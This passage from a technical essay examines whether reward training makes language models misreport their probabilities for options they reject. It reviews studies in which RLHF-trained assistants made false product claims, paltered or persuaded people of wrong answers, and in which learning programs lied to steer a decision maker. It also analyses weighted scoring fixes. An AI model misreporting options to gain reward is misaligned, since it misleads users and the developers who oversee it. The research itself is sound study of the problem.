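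Researchers can test logical consistency without any results. If exactly one of three repairs will work, their chances must add up to 1. Damani and colleagues ran a check of this kind, but on answers that the model had recommended. Similarly, the chance that "A or B" works can't be lower than the chance that B does. Researchers can also compare the model's numbers with its advice. If it recommends A and reports 0.05 for B, they can start a new conversation, say that A's part is out of stock, and ask whether to spend $150 on an attempt at B or buy a new machine for $1,000. The attempt is worth making only if B's chance is above 0.15, so recommending the attempt would contradict the reported 0.05.

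If a model's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't reveal which, and a single contradiction may be noise. A model that always gives the same false number for B, and gives advice that fits that number, will pass a check for contradictions.

### What happens to an answer once the model has rejected it

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind...* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model's probability for a rejected answer changes once the model can see its own choice. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two numbers was the latitude of a given city. They recorded the probability it gave each answer letter, rescaled to match its accuracy. They then asked for a final answer, using a prompt that either showed the model its first answer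 or replaced that answer with "xx". The prompt also contained advice, supposedly from another language model, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out. The model answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

Blank advice gave the model no new information after its first answer. When that answer was hidden, the model's confidence was almost exactly right, with an average error of 0.001. When the answer was visible, the model was overconfident by an average of 0.21 and never changed its answer. The two answers' probabilities add up to 1, so the rejected answer lost as much as the chosen one gained. With an average loss, a rejected answer that started at 0.30 would fall to 0.09.

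In a separate test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time and its own answer 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, also kept their answers more often when they could see them.

Advice had the opposite effect on the rejected answer. When the first answer was hidden and the advice favoured the other one, the model changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating on evidence) would justify. Its confidence in its original choice ended up 0.30 too low, and its probability for the rejected answer was too high by the same amount. A user who asks about a rejected option may therefore get quite different probabilities depending on whether the model can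 see its own recommendation and whether someone has just favoured the alternative. It would be safer to ask about an option in a separate conversation, before the model has recommended anything.

This finding is directly about rejected options, but it doesn't show that reward training caused the bias, because Kumaran and colleagues did not compare models before and after such training. They also measured the probabilities that models assigned to answer letters, which can differ from the probabilities a model would state in words.

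Other researchers ask models to state a probability for every answer, but the usual practice is still to score only the final one. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) does this in its main results. In one comparison, Qwen3-4B gave probabilities for its two best answers, its four best or all of them. The calibration error for the final answer was 0.230, 0.233 and 0.216 respectively, so rating more answers made little difference to it.

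That paper also scores the whole distribution, using a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all the answers and runs from 0 (best) to 2. The stated distributions scored 0.387 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 0.452 on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and 1.190 on MedXpertQA, a harder medical test. Spreading the probability evenly over *k* answers scores 1 − 1/k, which is always below 1, so the stated distributions on MedXpertQA were worse than an even spread. Training by reward improved the distributions as a whole.

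These scores include the rejected answers but don't measure the error on them separately. In the workshop example, the same score is 0.64 for the reports in the table and 0.515 for accurate reports, and all of the difference comes from B and C. But a model that put all its probability on a wrong answer would score 2 because of its recommendation. Researchers would need to report the error for the recommended answer separately from the error for the others.

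Asking for a full distribution doesn't always help either. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises experiments by Wang and others in which asking for one lowered both the Brier score and the calibration error on several sets of questions with a fixed list of answers, especially for smaller models. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard maths problems, it made both worse for Qwen3-4B. According to the same review, some studies of stated probabilities compare them with how often each answer appears in text, rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

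### Shopping advice

Shopping is closer to the repair case, because a customer who buys one item seldom finds out about the others. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a shop in which an assistant advises a customer on three items. The assistant has a table of each item's features, while the customer sees at most the prices. The customer, played by a larger language model, has a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. After talking to the assistant, the customer buys one item or nothing.

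The researchers trained assistants on two kinds of feedback. With *immediate feedback*, the customer judged the service right after the conversation. With *partial hindsight*, the customer first learned whether the item they had bought met the requirement. Partial hindsight is a form of outcome feedback, although the customer still judges the service as a whole.

Customers liked the assistants trained on immediate feedback but shouldn't have trusted them. The researchers scored the customer's benefit as 1 for a suitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and −1 for an unsuitable purchase. For Llama-2-7B trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, the average benefit was −0.71 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with partial hindsight. In a study with 200 people and a different model, 64% of buyers regretted their purchase when the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, compared with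 23% when it was trained with partial hindsight. The assistant made false claims in eight of ten scenarios with immediate feedback and in none with partial hindsight.

So feedback about the item bought made the assistants much more truthful in these tests, but one conversation suggests that it may leave false claims about the rejected items uncorrected. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant's table shows that A costs $950 and B costs $770, both with adjustable racks, and that C costs $584 but has no entry for its racks. The assistant trained with partial hindsight tells the customer that "the only option that meets your requirement is Option A". The customer buys A, and its racks do adjust, so the feedback doesn't reveal that B also met the requirement and cost $180 less.

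Liang and colleagues present this as a failure of their method, since partial hindsight includes no observations of the other items. They describe the assistant as withholding information, but "the only option" is also a false claim about B. Theory allows this kind of error when only the chosen item's result affects the reward. A single conversation can't show how common such claims are, or whether the assistant knew the claim was false, since a model of that size may have overlooked a line in the table.

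The simulated shop would make this easy to test, because the feature tables give the correct features of all three items. Researchers could count false claims about the items that customers did not buy and compare the counts under the two kinds of feedback. They could also test what the paper calls *oracle hindsight*, in which the customer gets all the information before judging. If false claims about unbought items were common after partial hindsight and rare after oracle hindsight, the missing feedback would be the likely cause.

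### Pleasing and persuading

In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group used the shop to compare what an assistant claims with what it believes. In each of 1,200 scenarios, they varied the information the assistant saw about whether the cheapest of the three items had the feature the customer wanted. Another language model then judged whether the assistant had claimed that the item had the feature. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF based on customer satisfaction.

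| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature was present: before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers estimated the assistant's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions, then measured how closely its claims followed those beliefs. Their index is 0 when claims and beliefs are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. They concluded that the model had kept most of its knowledge of the facts but become less committed to reporting it.

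They call this indifference to truth, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. But the false claims lean strongly in one direction, which makes this distortion rather than the aimless drift one would expect when the reward doesn't depend on the report.

The experiment offers only suggestive evidence about rejected options, because it doesn't separate cases in which the assistant recommended the cheapest item from cases in which it recommended another. The sample conversations in *RLHS* show assistants overstating the products' features, which is surprising because an assistant making a case for one item would be expected to run down the others. One assistant trained on immediate feedback says that all three televisions can play 3D films, although its table doesn't specify this for the cheapest. Another says that two televisions have 8K resolution when neither does. Customers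 like good news, and an assistant can please them by praising everything on the list. Whether training leads a model to understate or overstate its rejected options may therefore depend on what its raters like to hear.

A count of false claims would miss *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. *Machine Bullshit* also measured paltering. In the shop, it rose by 57.8% after RLHF, and its estimated harm to the customer nearly doubled. An adviser could palter about repair B by listing its drawbacks accurately and leaving out how often it works.

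An older experiment comes closer to rewarding a persuasive case. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B questions about long passages, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. The model chose an answer and argued for it, and people had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. RLHF barely changed how often the model was right, but people accepted its wrong answers more often. The rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model was trained on judgments of such arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it was trained on general chat preferences.

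When a question has only two answers, anyone who accepts the wrong one rejects the right one. The trained model was therefore better at leading people away from a correct answer, often by inventing or cherry-picking evidence for its own choice. Wen and colleagues did not measure what the model said about the other answer. Their result shows that RLHF can make one-sided arguments more effective, which makes it more plausible that models misreport the options they reject but does not demonstrate it.

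### People who can profit from lying

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested the steering incentive directly, but on people. The 398 participants, recruited online, traded in two markets, one for each of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black, and the traders knew the exact contents. A computerised decision maker, whose goal was to draw a black ball, used the market prices to judge the urns. In the version closest to the repair case, it drew only from the urn with the higher price and cancelled all trades in the other market. A trader could then gain by pushing down the price of the better urn and trading on the worse one. In a comparison version, it drew from both urns, so lying had no such advantage.

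Each person traded alone for eight rounds. On average, lying paid about five times as much as honest trading, but the worse urn had the higher price in only 21.8% of rounds when the decision maker always drew from the higher-priced urn, compared with 17.4% when the decision maker drew from both. The total pricing error was 17% higher than in the comparison version in rounds where lying paid, and not significantly different in rounds where it didn't. When the rule favoured the higher-priced urn without always choosing it, the worse urn had the higher price in 21.5% of rounds.

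These lies are directly about rejected options, because the false price is for the better urn, which is then not drawn from. They were also fairly rare. Most of the mistaken rankings would have happened without them, because people traded carelessly or stopped too soon.

In a second experiment with 186 people, each participant traded alongside one other person, who could undo a false price. Teschner and colleagues found no significant sign of manipulation and concluded that the second trader eliminated it. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimated effect on pricing errors was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5.0, which doesn't rule out the 5.7-point increase they found when people traded alone.

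The researchers also suggest that traders have an ingrained habit of moving a price towards what they believe. During trial runs, the researchers themselves were tempted to price honestly, although they knew exactly how to profit from lying. A language model may have picked up a similar habit from human writing. But these traders had little chance to unlearn it in eight rounds, whereas reinforcement learning can reward a model for a profitable lie over many thousands of attempts.

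## Does choosing at random now and then restore the incentive?

A false report about repair B doesn't lower a model's score if nobody ever tries B. Chen and colleagues propose trying B occasionally and giving those rare trials more weight. The user picks a repair at random, with a known probability for each, and the developers divide the score for the repair tried by its probability. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*.

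Write φ_A and φ_B for the two chances. With probability φ_A the user tries A, and the model earns S(r_A, x_A)/φ_A, where S is any strictly proper score, r_A is the report for A and x_A is A's result. The same holds for B, so the expected reward is

φ_A · E[S(r_A, x_A)]/φ_A + φ_B · E[S(r_B, x_B)]/φ_B

= E[S(r_A, x_A)] + E[S(r_B, x_B)].

The chances cancel out, so the model's expected reward is the same as if the user could try both repairs and the developers scored both reports. Lying about either repair therefore lowers its expected reward.

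Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to count, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the mark on the graded question by its chance. A student's expected mark is then the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam.

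Suppose the user tries the repair with the higher reported chance of success 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The model believes 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B and reports both honestly. The average success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4875, which costs an average of $12.50 per machine if a replacement costs $1,000. However, the developers can now multiply B's score by 20 whenever the user tries B. Reporting 0.05 for B instead of 0.25 adds 0.04 to the expected Brier penalty on such a trial, or 0.8 after multiplying by 20. Since the user tries B on only one machine in 20, the lie adds an average of 0.04 per machine, the same as when the workshop could test both repairs.

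Random choice without the weights would leave the steering problem in place. Under an unweighted Brier penalty, an honest model's expected penalty is 0.247. If the model understates A as 0.2, the user chooses B 95% of the time, and the expected penalty falls to 0.195. With the weights, the expected penalty is 0.4375 for an honest model, and the same understatement raises it to 0.5275, because the false number for A counts in full even though the user now rarely tries A.

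The user can see the report before setting the chances. Chen and colleagues point out that the forecaster only has to trust that every option will have some chance and that the weights will match those chances. A user can therefore experiment more when doing so would barely lower the success rate. If the reports were 0.5 for A and 0.45 for B, trying B 5% of the time would lower it by only 0.0025.

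### Which scores work

Dividing a whole score by a probability is the simplest construction, and Chen and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 describes all the others. It requires that honesty be the only best report, and that the expected score of a given report be the same whatever chances the decision maker ends up using. A decision rule and a score meet both conditions if and only if the rule has full support and the score has the form

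G(r) − G′(r)·r + G′(r)[a, x]/φ_a,

where *r* is the whole report, *a* the action taken and *x* its result. G is a strictly convex function (one that curves upwards everywhere), and its value at *r* is the expected reward of an honest model whose beliefs are *r*. G′(r)[a, x] is its slope with respect to the probability that action *a* leads to result *x*, and G′(r)·r adds up all such slopes times the reported probabilities. Only the last term depends on what happened, so only that term has to carry the weight.

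Taking G to be r_A² + r_B² gives a reward for the two repairs:

2r_a c_a/φ_a − (r_A² + r_B²),

where c_a is 1 if the repair that the user tries works and 0 if it fails. It extends the RLCR reward, 2rc − r², to both repairs. The model pays for shares in A and in B whatever happens, and collects only on the repair that the user tries. With honest reports and a 5% chance for B, it pays 0.3125 in total. It then receives about 1.05 if the user tries A and A works, or 10 if the user tries B and B works.

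*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) presents a market design that works this way. A trader buys a share in B up front, and the share pays 1/φ_B dollars if the decision maker tries B and it works. Here φ_B is the probability that B is tried, so at 5% the share pays $20. A trader who thinks B has a 25% chance of working values the share at 0.05 × 0.25 × $20, or 25 cents. An ordinary $1 share in B's success would be worth the same to that trader if B were certain to be tried.

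The formula also explains the narrow exception in which a strictly proper score exists without full support. If the user picks each repair with a chance proportional to its report, then φ_a is r_a/(r_A + r_B), and the reward simplifies to

2c_a(r_A + r_B) − (r_A² + r_B²).

As the report for B approaches zero, so does the chance of trying B, but the model's stake in B shrinks at the same rate, so the payment stays finite. Theorem 4.3 limits such exceptions. The reports that exclude an option are always *nowhere dense*, meaning that any region of possible reports, however small, contains a smaller region where every option has some chance of being tried.

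### The price of rare trials

A user who dislikes B could lower the chance of trying it from 5% to 1% or 0.1%. The model's expected reward would not change, but the reward would become much noisier, because the developers would learn about B from fewer trials and weight each one more heavily. The table uses the same beliefs as before. Its last column estimates how many machines the developers need before the extra penalty for reporting 0.05 for B, summed over all machines, has an expected value twice its standard deviation.

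| Chance of trying B | Loss in success rate | Weight on B's score | Standard deviation of B's weighted penalty | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 2 | 0.36 | 150 |
| 5% | 0.0125 | 20 | 1.27 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 100 | 2.86 | 7,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.00025 | 1,000 | 9.06 | 79,000 |

In every row the user tries B just under 80 times and gives up about 20 successful repairs. Making the trials rarer spreads this loss over more machines without reducing it. Hudson makes the same point about training in general, noting that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of data.

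Developers can remove some of the noise by subtracting a fixed baseline before weighting and adding it back afterwards, a common method studied in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024). The average stays the same, but the weight multiplies a smaller number. If the developers guess that B's penalty will be about 0.19 and weight only the difference from that guess, the standard deviation at a 5% chance falls from 1.27 to 0.97. Most of the noise remains because it comes from B's result, which no baseline can predict.

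For people who stake money, the noise is also a financial risk. In an example from Wang and Pfeiffer's market paper, a forecaster lowers the probability of an outcome from 0.5 to 0.12 and is paid by a weighted log score. If the outcome occurs anyway, the forecaster loses about 2.9 points when the action had a 50% chance of being chosen and about 29 when it had a 5% chance. Their share-based market limits this loss to the price the trader has already paid, but it moves the risk to the organiser, whose possible loss is unlimited because traders can buy any number of shares. A cautious forecaster may also distort a report to avoid a large loss, since the guarantee of honesty assumes that forecasters are risk-neutral.

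### Carrying out the bad draw

Someone who chooses at random will eventually have to use the repair that looks worse, after they have seen the report and when they can make only one attempt. Chen and colleagues concede that a commitment to do this may not be credible. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and the weights depend on those probabilities.

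Small departures from the plan can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose the developers assume a 5% chance of choosing the worse-looking repair, but users ignore three out of four of those draws and use the favourite instead. The score for the worse-looking repair then counts only a quarter as much as it should. An honest model's expected penalty is 0.307, while a model that understates A as 0.24 makes B the favourite and lowers its expected penalty to 0.274. If users ignored every such draw, the rule would be deterministic again, despite the announced 5% chance.

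Some options are too harmful to try even once. *Decision Markets Implementations* (Wang, 2023) notes that when a doctor chooses between two treatments, giving a patient the one with the worse forecast seems unethical. Making the harmful choice very unlikely doesn't always solve the problem. If an action would cause $10 million in damage, a 0.1% chance of taking it costs an average of $10,000 per decision, and the damage may be impossible to undo.

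The main reply is that the decision maker can make the average loss per decision as small as they like by choosing the preferred action with a probability close enough to 1. This is a good answer for a company that makes millions of low-stakes decisions, such as which product to show a customer, but a poor one for a hospital that makes a hundred decisions of a given kind each year. As the table shows, the hospital would need a long time to collect the evidence.

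Developers could also confine random choice to cases where a mistake would matter little, such as machines already due to be scrapped. Honest reporting would then be strictly best in those cases. But a model that can recognise a low-stakes case has no such incentive in a high-stakes one, and the theorems don't establish whether a trained model would still report honestly there. If developers vary the stakes in ways the model can't detect, they have to accept some random choices in high-stakes cases.

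In a simulator, developers can try both repairs and don't need to choose at random. The reward then favours predicting the simulator's results. If B works 40% of the time in the simulator and the model believes it works 25% of the time on real machines, the model gets the most reward by reporting 40%. That report may still be more useful than an unchecked one, but it isn't the model's belief about the real repair.

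Developers can exclude dangerous options using a list that doesn't depend on the model's report. The theorem still applies to the remaining options, so the model has a strict incentive to be honest about those, but not about the excluded ones. Letting the model's report decide what to exclude would be worse, because a falsely low report could then exclude an option and never be tested. Hudson shows that competition between several predictors can relax this restriction.

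### What simulated forecasters learned

In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) tested the weighted score on simple learning programs. A decision maker chooses between two urns and wants a "red" one, in which two thirds of the balls are red, rather than a "blue" one, in which one third are. Each program receives the colour of one ball from one of the urns and revises the current forecast for both. It earns a log score for how much it improves the forecast, and policy gradients adjust its forecasting formula.

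The decision maker took the urn with the higher final forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, and weighted the scores accordingly. The error in the final forecasts fell close to zero, whether 3, 5, 9 or 15 programs each saw one ball or a single program saw them all. The decision maker still found red urns less often than an ideal observer who always picked the better urn, and Wang and Pfeiffer attribute the gap to the random choices.

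They then removed the random choice, so the decision maker always took the urn with the higher forecast. In most runs with a single program, the program still learned to forecast accurately, even though it could have earned more by lying. In other runs, it learned to understate the forecast for one urn. After seeing a red ball from urn 1, it gave an accurate forecast for urn 1 and a falsely low one for urn 2. The decision maker would then open urn 1, and the program would earn a reward because its information had improved that urn's forecast.

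No program learned the corresponding lie after a blue ball. A blue ball makes urn 1 look worse, so the program would have to understate urn 2 by much more to change the choice. A smaller lie would leave urn 2 as the choice and lower the program's score. Gradient learning moves in small steps, so it didn't get past these smaller lies to the ones large enough to raise the score.

When three programs reported in turn, the first learned to give forecasts that were too high for both urns, and the other two corrected them. The final forecasts were as accurate as with random choice, but the first program earned far more than the others.

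These results suggest that gradient training will often fail to find a lie that would increase the reward, which is some reassurance for developers who can't choose at random. But each program had only twelve adjustable numbers and could not reason about its reward. A language model that works out how its score depends on the user's choice might go straight to the large lie.

### Learning about every option from one sample

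Language models already choose at random when developers sample their responses during training. Developers can use this to train a whole set of probabilities if the model's chance of choosing each option is also its report for that option. A model that reports 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B would then choose A 70% of the time. Ordinary reward training does not make these probabilities serve as reports, but a different reward can.

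*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and credits it to an open-source project by Anthony Maio. The model samples an option *a* from its reported distribution *p* and receives the reward c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option was right and 0 otherwise. A right answer therefore gets a larger reward if the model gave it a low probability, and a wrong answer gets a larger penalty if the model gave it a high one.

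A policy-gradient update multiplies the reward by ∇log p_a, the direction that makes the sampled option more likely. The average update over the model's own random choices is

Σ p_a(c_a − p_a)∇log p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a)∇p_a

= −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)².

The first step uses ∇log p_a = ∇p_a/p_a, and the second uses the derivative of a square. The last sum is the Brier score over *all* the options, including those the model did not sample. So each update uses feedback on only one option, but the average update moves the whole distribution in the direction that reduces the Brier score, at half the rate of direct training on that score. The division by p_a in ∇log p_a is inverse-probability weighting again, since p_a is the chance that the model samples option a.

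Suppose exactly one of two options is right, with true chances of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. A model that starts by giving each a probability of 0.5 earns an average of 0.2 when it samples A and −0.2 when it samples B, so training shifts probability to A. At 0.7 and 0.3, both averages are zero and the shift stops. Under RLVR, the shift would continue until A had all the probability.

This method is useful when developers can learn only whether the chosen action was right. Antunes and colleagues, for example, build models that sort court documents for a public legal office. If the office sends a document to the wrong unit, it learns that the choice was wrong but not which unit was right. When developers do know the right answer, they recommend training on the proper score directly, because it has the same optimum without the sampling noise. They do this themselves, since their synthetic training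 documents come with labels.

The identity describes an average update, and real training can behave differently. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) note in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that a Brier reward can in principle train calibrated forecasters from outcomes alone, but report that RLVR degrades calibration in practice. RLCR improved calibration in the question-answering experiments, so the training details evidently matter.

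### When the model maximises the reward itself

The update treats c_a − p_a as a number supplied from outside, although the model's own report is part of it. A strategic model that chose its report to earn the highest average reward would take this into account. If it reports *x* for A and 1 − *x* for B, its average reward is

0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) − x² − (1 − x)²,

which is highest at x = 0.6. The honest report of (0.7, 0.3) earns 0 on average and (0.6, 0.4) earns 0.02. In general, the best report lies halfway between the true chances and an even split. Gradient updates of the kind above would settle at the truth, but a developer who trained many models and kept the one with the highest reward would favour the one that reported 0.6.

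The reward 2c_a − Σp², where the sum runs over all the options, removes this gap. If *q* stands for the true chances, the average reward is Σq² − Σ(p − q)², which is highest only when the report equals the true chances. This is the same reward as in the exception for proportional choice, with reports that add up to 1.

A developer who switches to this reward also has to include the derivative of Σp² in the update. The term Σp² is the same whichever option the model samples, so if the update treats it as a fixed number, it acts as a baseline and its effect averages to zero. That leaves only a reward for being right, and the model will end up putting all its probability on A.

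The reward c_a − p_a + ½Σp² has the same average update as the original, which still settles at the truth. The added term also makes honesty the best choice for a strategic model. In the example, the honest report now earns 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for (0.6, 0.4).

All these rewards lead to worse choices when the option is drawn at random from the model's reported distribution. A model that honestly reports 0.7 for A and 0.3 for the other option chooses correctly 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas always choosing A would succeed 70% of the time. This 12-point loss is much larger than the loss in the scheme with rare trials.

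Developers can reduce the success lost to random choice by setting the chance of choosing each option separately from its reported probability. If they choose A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, the success rate is 68%. They then have to multiply each update by the option's reported probability divided by its actual chance of being chosen, which is about 0.74 for A and 6 for B. This keeps the average update the same as before, but the rare updates for B are large, so the noise from small probabilities returns.

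### When more than one option could work

A single distribution suits the court documents because each one belongs with one unit, but it often doesn't suit repairs, because several might work on the same machine, or none might. If repair A has a 0.5 chance of working on a machine and repair B has a 0.25 chance, the two chances add up to 0.75, but the model's probabilities of choosing A and B have to add up to 1.

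With the reward c_a − p_a, training settles where the gap between the true chance and the reported probability is the same for every option. For these repairs, it settles at 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B. It settles at the same two numbers on a machine where A works 90% of the time and B 65%. The distribution can therefore show the difference of 0.25 between the repairs' chances but not the chances themselves, as with the preference pairs in RLHF.

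Antunes and colleagues' models can include an explicit "none of these" option. This would help if at most one of the repairs could work, since A, B and "neither" could then have chances of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. It would not help if both might work. The extra option is also hard to test, because a user who accepts "neither" and buys a new machine never finds out whether A or B would have fixed the old one.

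To report both chances, the model needs to give each repair its own probability, and these probabilities don't have to sum to 1. They therefore can't also be used as the chances of choosing each repair, so the developers have to set those chances themselves and divide each repair's score by its chance of being chosen.

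## Does training the model to predict every option's result fix the problem?

Random trials penalize lying about repair B, but they send some users to a repair that looks worse. Developers can instead try to score the model's predictions about B directly, by adding an *auxiliary prediction objective* to the reward for the recommendation. Several recent training methods include one, though usually to make models more capable or better calibrated rather than more honest about rejected options.

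A prediction objective can make the model honest about the alternatives only if it scores predictions about options the model did not recommend. It also must not reward the model for recommending whatever is easiest to predict. RLCR's bonus for correct answers is large enough to avoid rewarding predictable failures, but RLCR scores only the recommended answer.

An objective that covers a fixed list of options passes both parts of this test. Suppose a workshop has two identical faulty machines, tries both repairs, and gives the model the reward

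c − (w/2)[(r_A − x_A)² + (r_B − x_B)²].

Here c is 1 if the recommended repair works and 0 if it fails, r_A and r_B are the reports, x_A and x_B are the results, and w is the weight on the predictions. An honest model that gives A a 0.5 chance of working and B a 0.25 chance has an expected total squared error of 0.4375 whichever repair it recommends. The expected reward for recommending A is therefore 0.25 higher than for recommending B, whatever the weight. When the penalty covered only the recommended option, a weight of 3 was enough to make a repair that was certain to fail the best recommendation.

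The developers have to set the list of options before the model answers. If the model can choose which options count, it may be able to raise its score by listing ones whose results are easy to predict.

### Several answers and an answer key

With label feedback, developers can score any answer the model gives. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* uses this to extend RLCR. The model reasons once and then writes K different answers, each with a confidence. In the simpler version, *Multi-Answer RLVR*, the model earns one point for every correct answer. *Multi-Answer RLCR* also subtracts the average Brier penalty, so the reward is

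Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is correct and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ is the model's confidence in it. If two of the answers are the same, the model gets no reward.

Misstating the confidence in the third answer now costs as much as misstating the confidence in the first. But the model decides which answers to list, so it might gain by listing answers that it knows are wrong. An answer with a chance *p* of being correct, honestly reported, adds

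p − p(1 − p)/K

to the expected reward. This always rises with *p*, so the model does best to list the likeliest answers. The project page for *Reaching Beyond the Mode* reports a proof that the reward favours correct and calibrated sets of answers under any bounded proper scoring rule. The formula also shows how much room developers have to increase the penalty. If they multiply it by *w*, a hopeless answer becomes more attractive than an unlikely one only when *w* is greater than K.

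The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers to each problem on three kinds of task. DDXPlus describes patients, and several diagnoses can count as correct for the same patient. The HotPotQA questions have one right answer each, but the researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. MBPP consists of short programming tasks, each with more than one correct solution. The table compares the three-answer models with a model trained by ordinary RLCR to give one answer.

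| | DDXPlus | HotPotQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of top answer: single-answer RLCR | 55% | 17% | 27% |
| Accuracy of top answer: Multi-Answer RLCR | 43% | 19% | 48% |
| Calibration error of top answer: single-answer RLCR | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Calibration error of top answer: Multi-Answer RLCR | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error over all three answers: Multi-Answer RLVR | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
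| Calibration error over all three answers: Multi-Answer RLCR | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

On medical diagnosis, scoring the confidences cut the calibration error over all three answers from 0.10 to 0.04. The Brier score, which also depends on how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, improved only from 0.19 to 0.18. The model's three answers included 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, and the first was right 43% of the time, so the second and third must have been right about 17% of the time on average. A model that gave confidences of 0.43, 0.17 and 0.17 for every patient would also have a Brier score of about 0.18. So the trained model's confidences were about right on average, but they seem to have been little help in identifying which patients the second and third diagnoses fitted.

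The accuracy of the top answer fell from 55% to 43% on DDXPlus. The reward counts correct answers regardless of order, so a set that lists the right diagnosis third gets the same reward as one that lists it first. A developer who also needs a good single recommendation could add a bonus for a correct first answer. Accuracy rose on the programming tasks, so the drop isn't inevitable.

### Confidences that add up to one

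On HotPotQA, the three-answer model's confidence in its top answer was much worse calibrated than the single-answer model's. The researchers found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1. That would be right if one of the three answers were always correct, but they included the correct answer less than 30% of the time. If the confidences add up to 1 and the answers' chances of being correct add up to 0.27, the confidences are too high by an average of 0.24, which is close to the measured error of 0.21.

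The reward favoured lower confidences, because stating one third for an answer with a 9% chance of being correct adds about 0.06 to the expected Brier penalty. But reinforcement learning can reinforce lower totals only if the model sometimes produces them, and the researchers report that exploration did not overcome the habit.

The training rules may also have contributed. On questions with one right answer, the model lost its reward if its confidences added up to more than 1. A total of exactly 1 avoided this penalty, and nothing in the format indicated that a lower total was acceptable.

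One of the paper's medical examples has the same pattern. A 61-year-old man is coughing up blood and has chest pain and a fever. The answer key accepts nine diagnoses, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The Multi-Answer RLCR model gives pulmonary embolism a confidence of 0.45, pneumonia 0.35 and tuberculosis 0.20. These add up to 1 even though several diagnoses can count as correct. The single-answer RLCR model names only pulmonary embolism, with a confidence of 0.75, so a doctor who relied on it would not have seen any of the accepted diagnoses.

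The researchers also asked ordinary single-answer models for three answers. On DDXPlus, the single-answer RLCR model produced 0.49 correct diagnoses per set, compared with 0.77 for the model trained on sets. But they don't report how well calibrated the single-answer models were on their second and third answers. Comparing that calibration with the set-trained model's would show directly whether rewarding only the recommended answer leaves a model's confidence in the others less accurate than training on all of them.

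### Asking for a full distribution

Another approach is to have the model divide all its probability among the possible answers. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* compares this with two simpler requests, one for a confidence in a single answer and one for the two best guesses with a probability for each. For open-ended questions, the full distribution includes "None of the above". The table gives the calibration error of the final answer.

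| Model | Questions | One answer | Two best guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Multiple-choice | 0.425 | 0.393 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-4B | Open-ended | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.331 |
| GPT-4.1 | Multiple-choice | 0.263 | 0.178 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4.1 | Open-ended | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-4B after reward training | Multiple-choice | 0.318 | 0.261 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-4B after reward training | Open-ended | 0.254 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

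Much of the improvement comes from requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. When the researchers dropped this requirement, Qwen3-4B's error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.202 to 0.391. The requirement helped on these questions because the distributions cover every possible answer. It hurt on HotPotQA because the sets there left out most of the possible answers.

The training reward scored only the confidence in the final answer, not in the rejected ones, and gave a flat −1 if the probabilities did not add up to 1. Even so, the Brier score for the whole distribution improved slightly on all three sets of multiple-choice questions, for example from 0.387 to 0.347 on MedQA.

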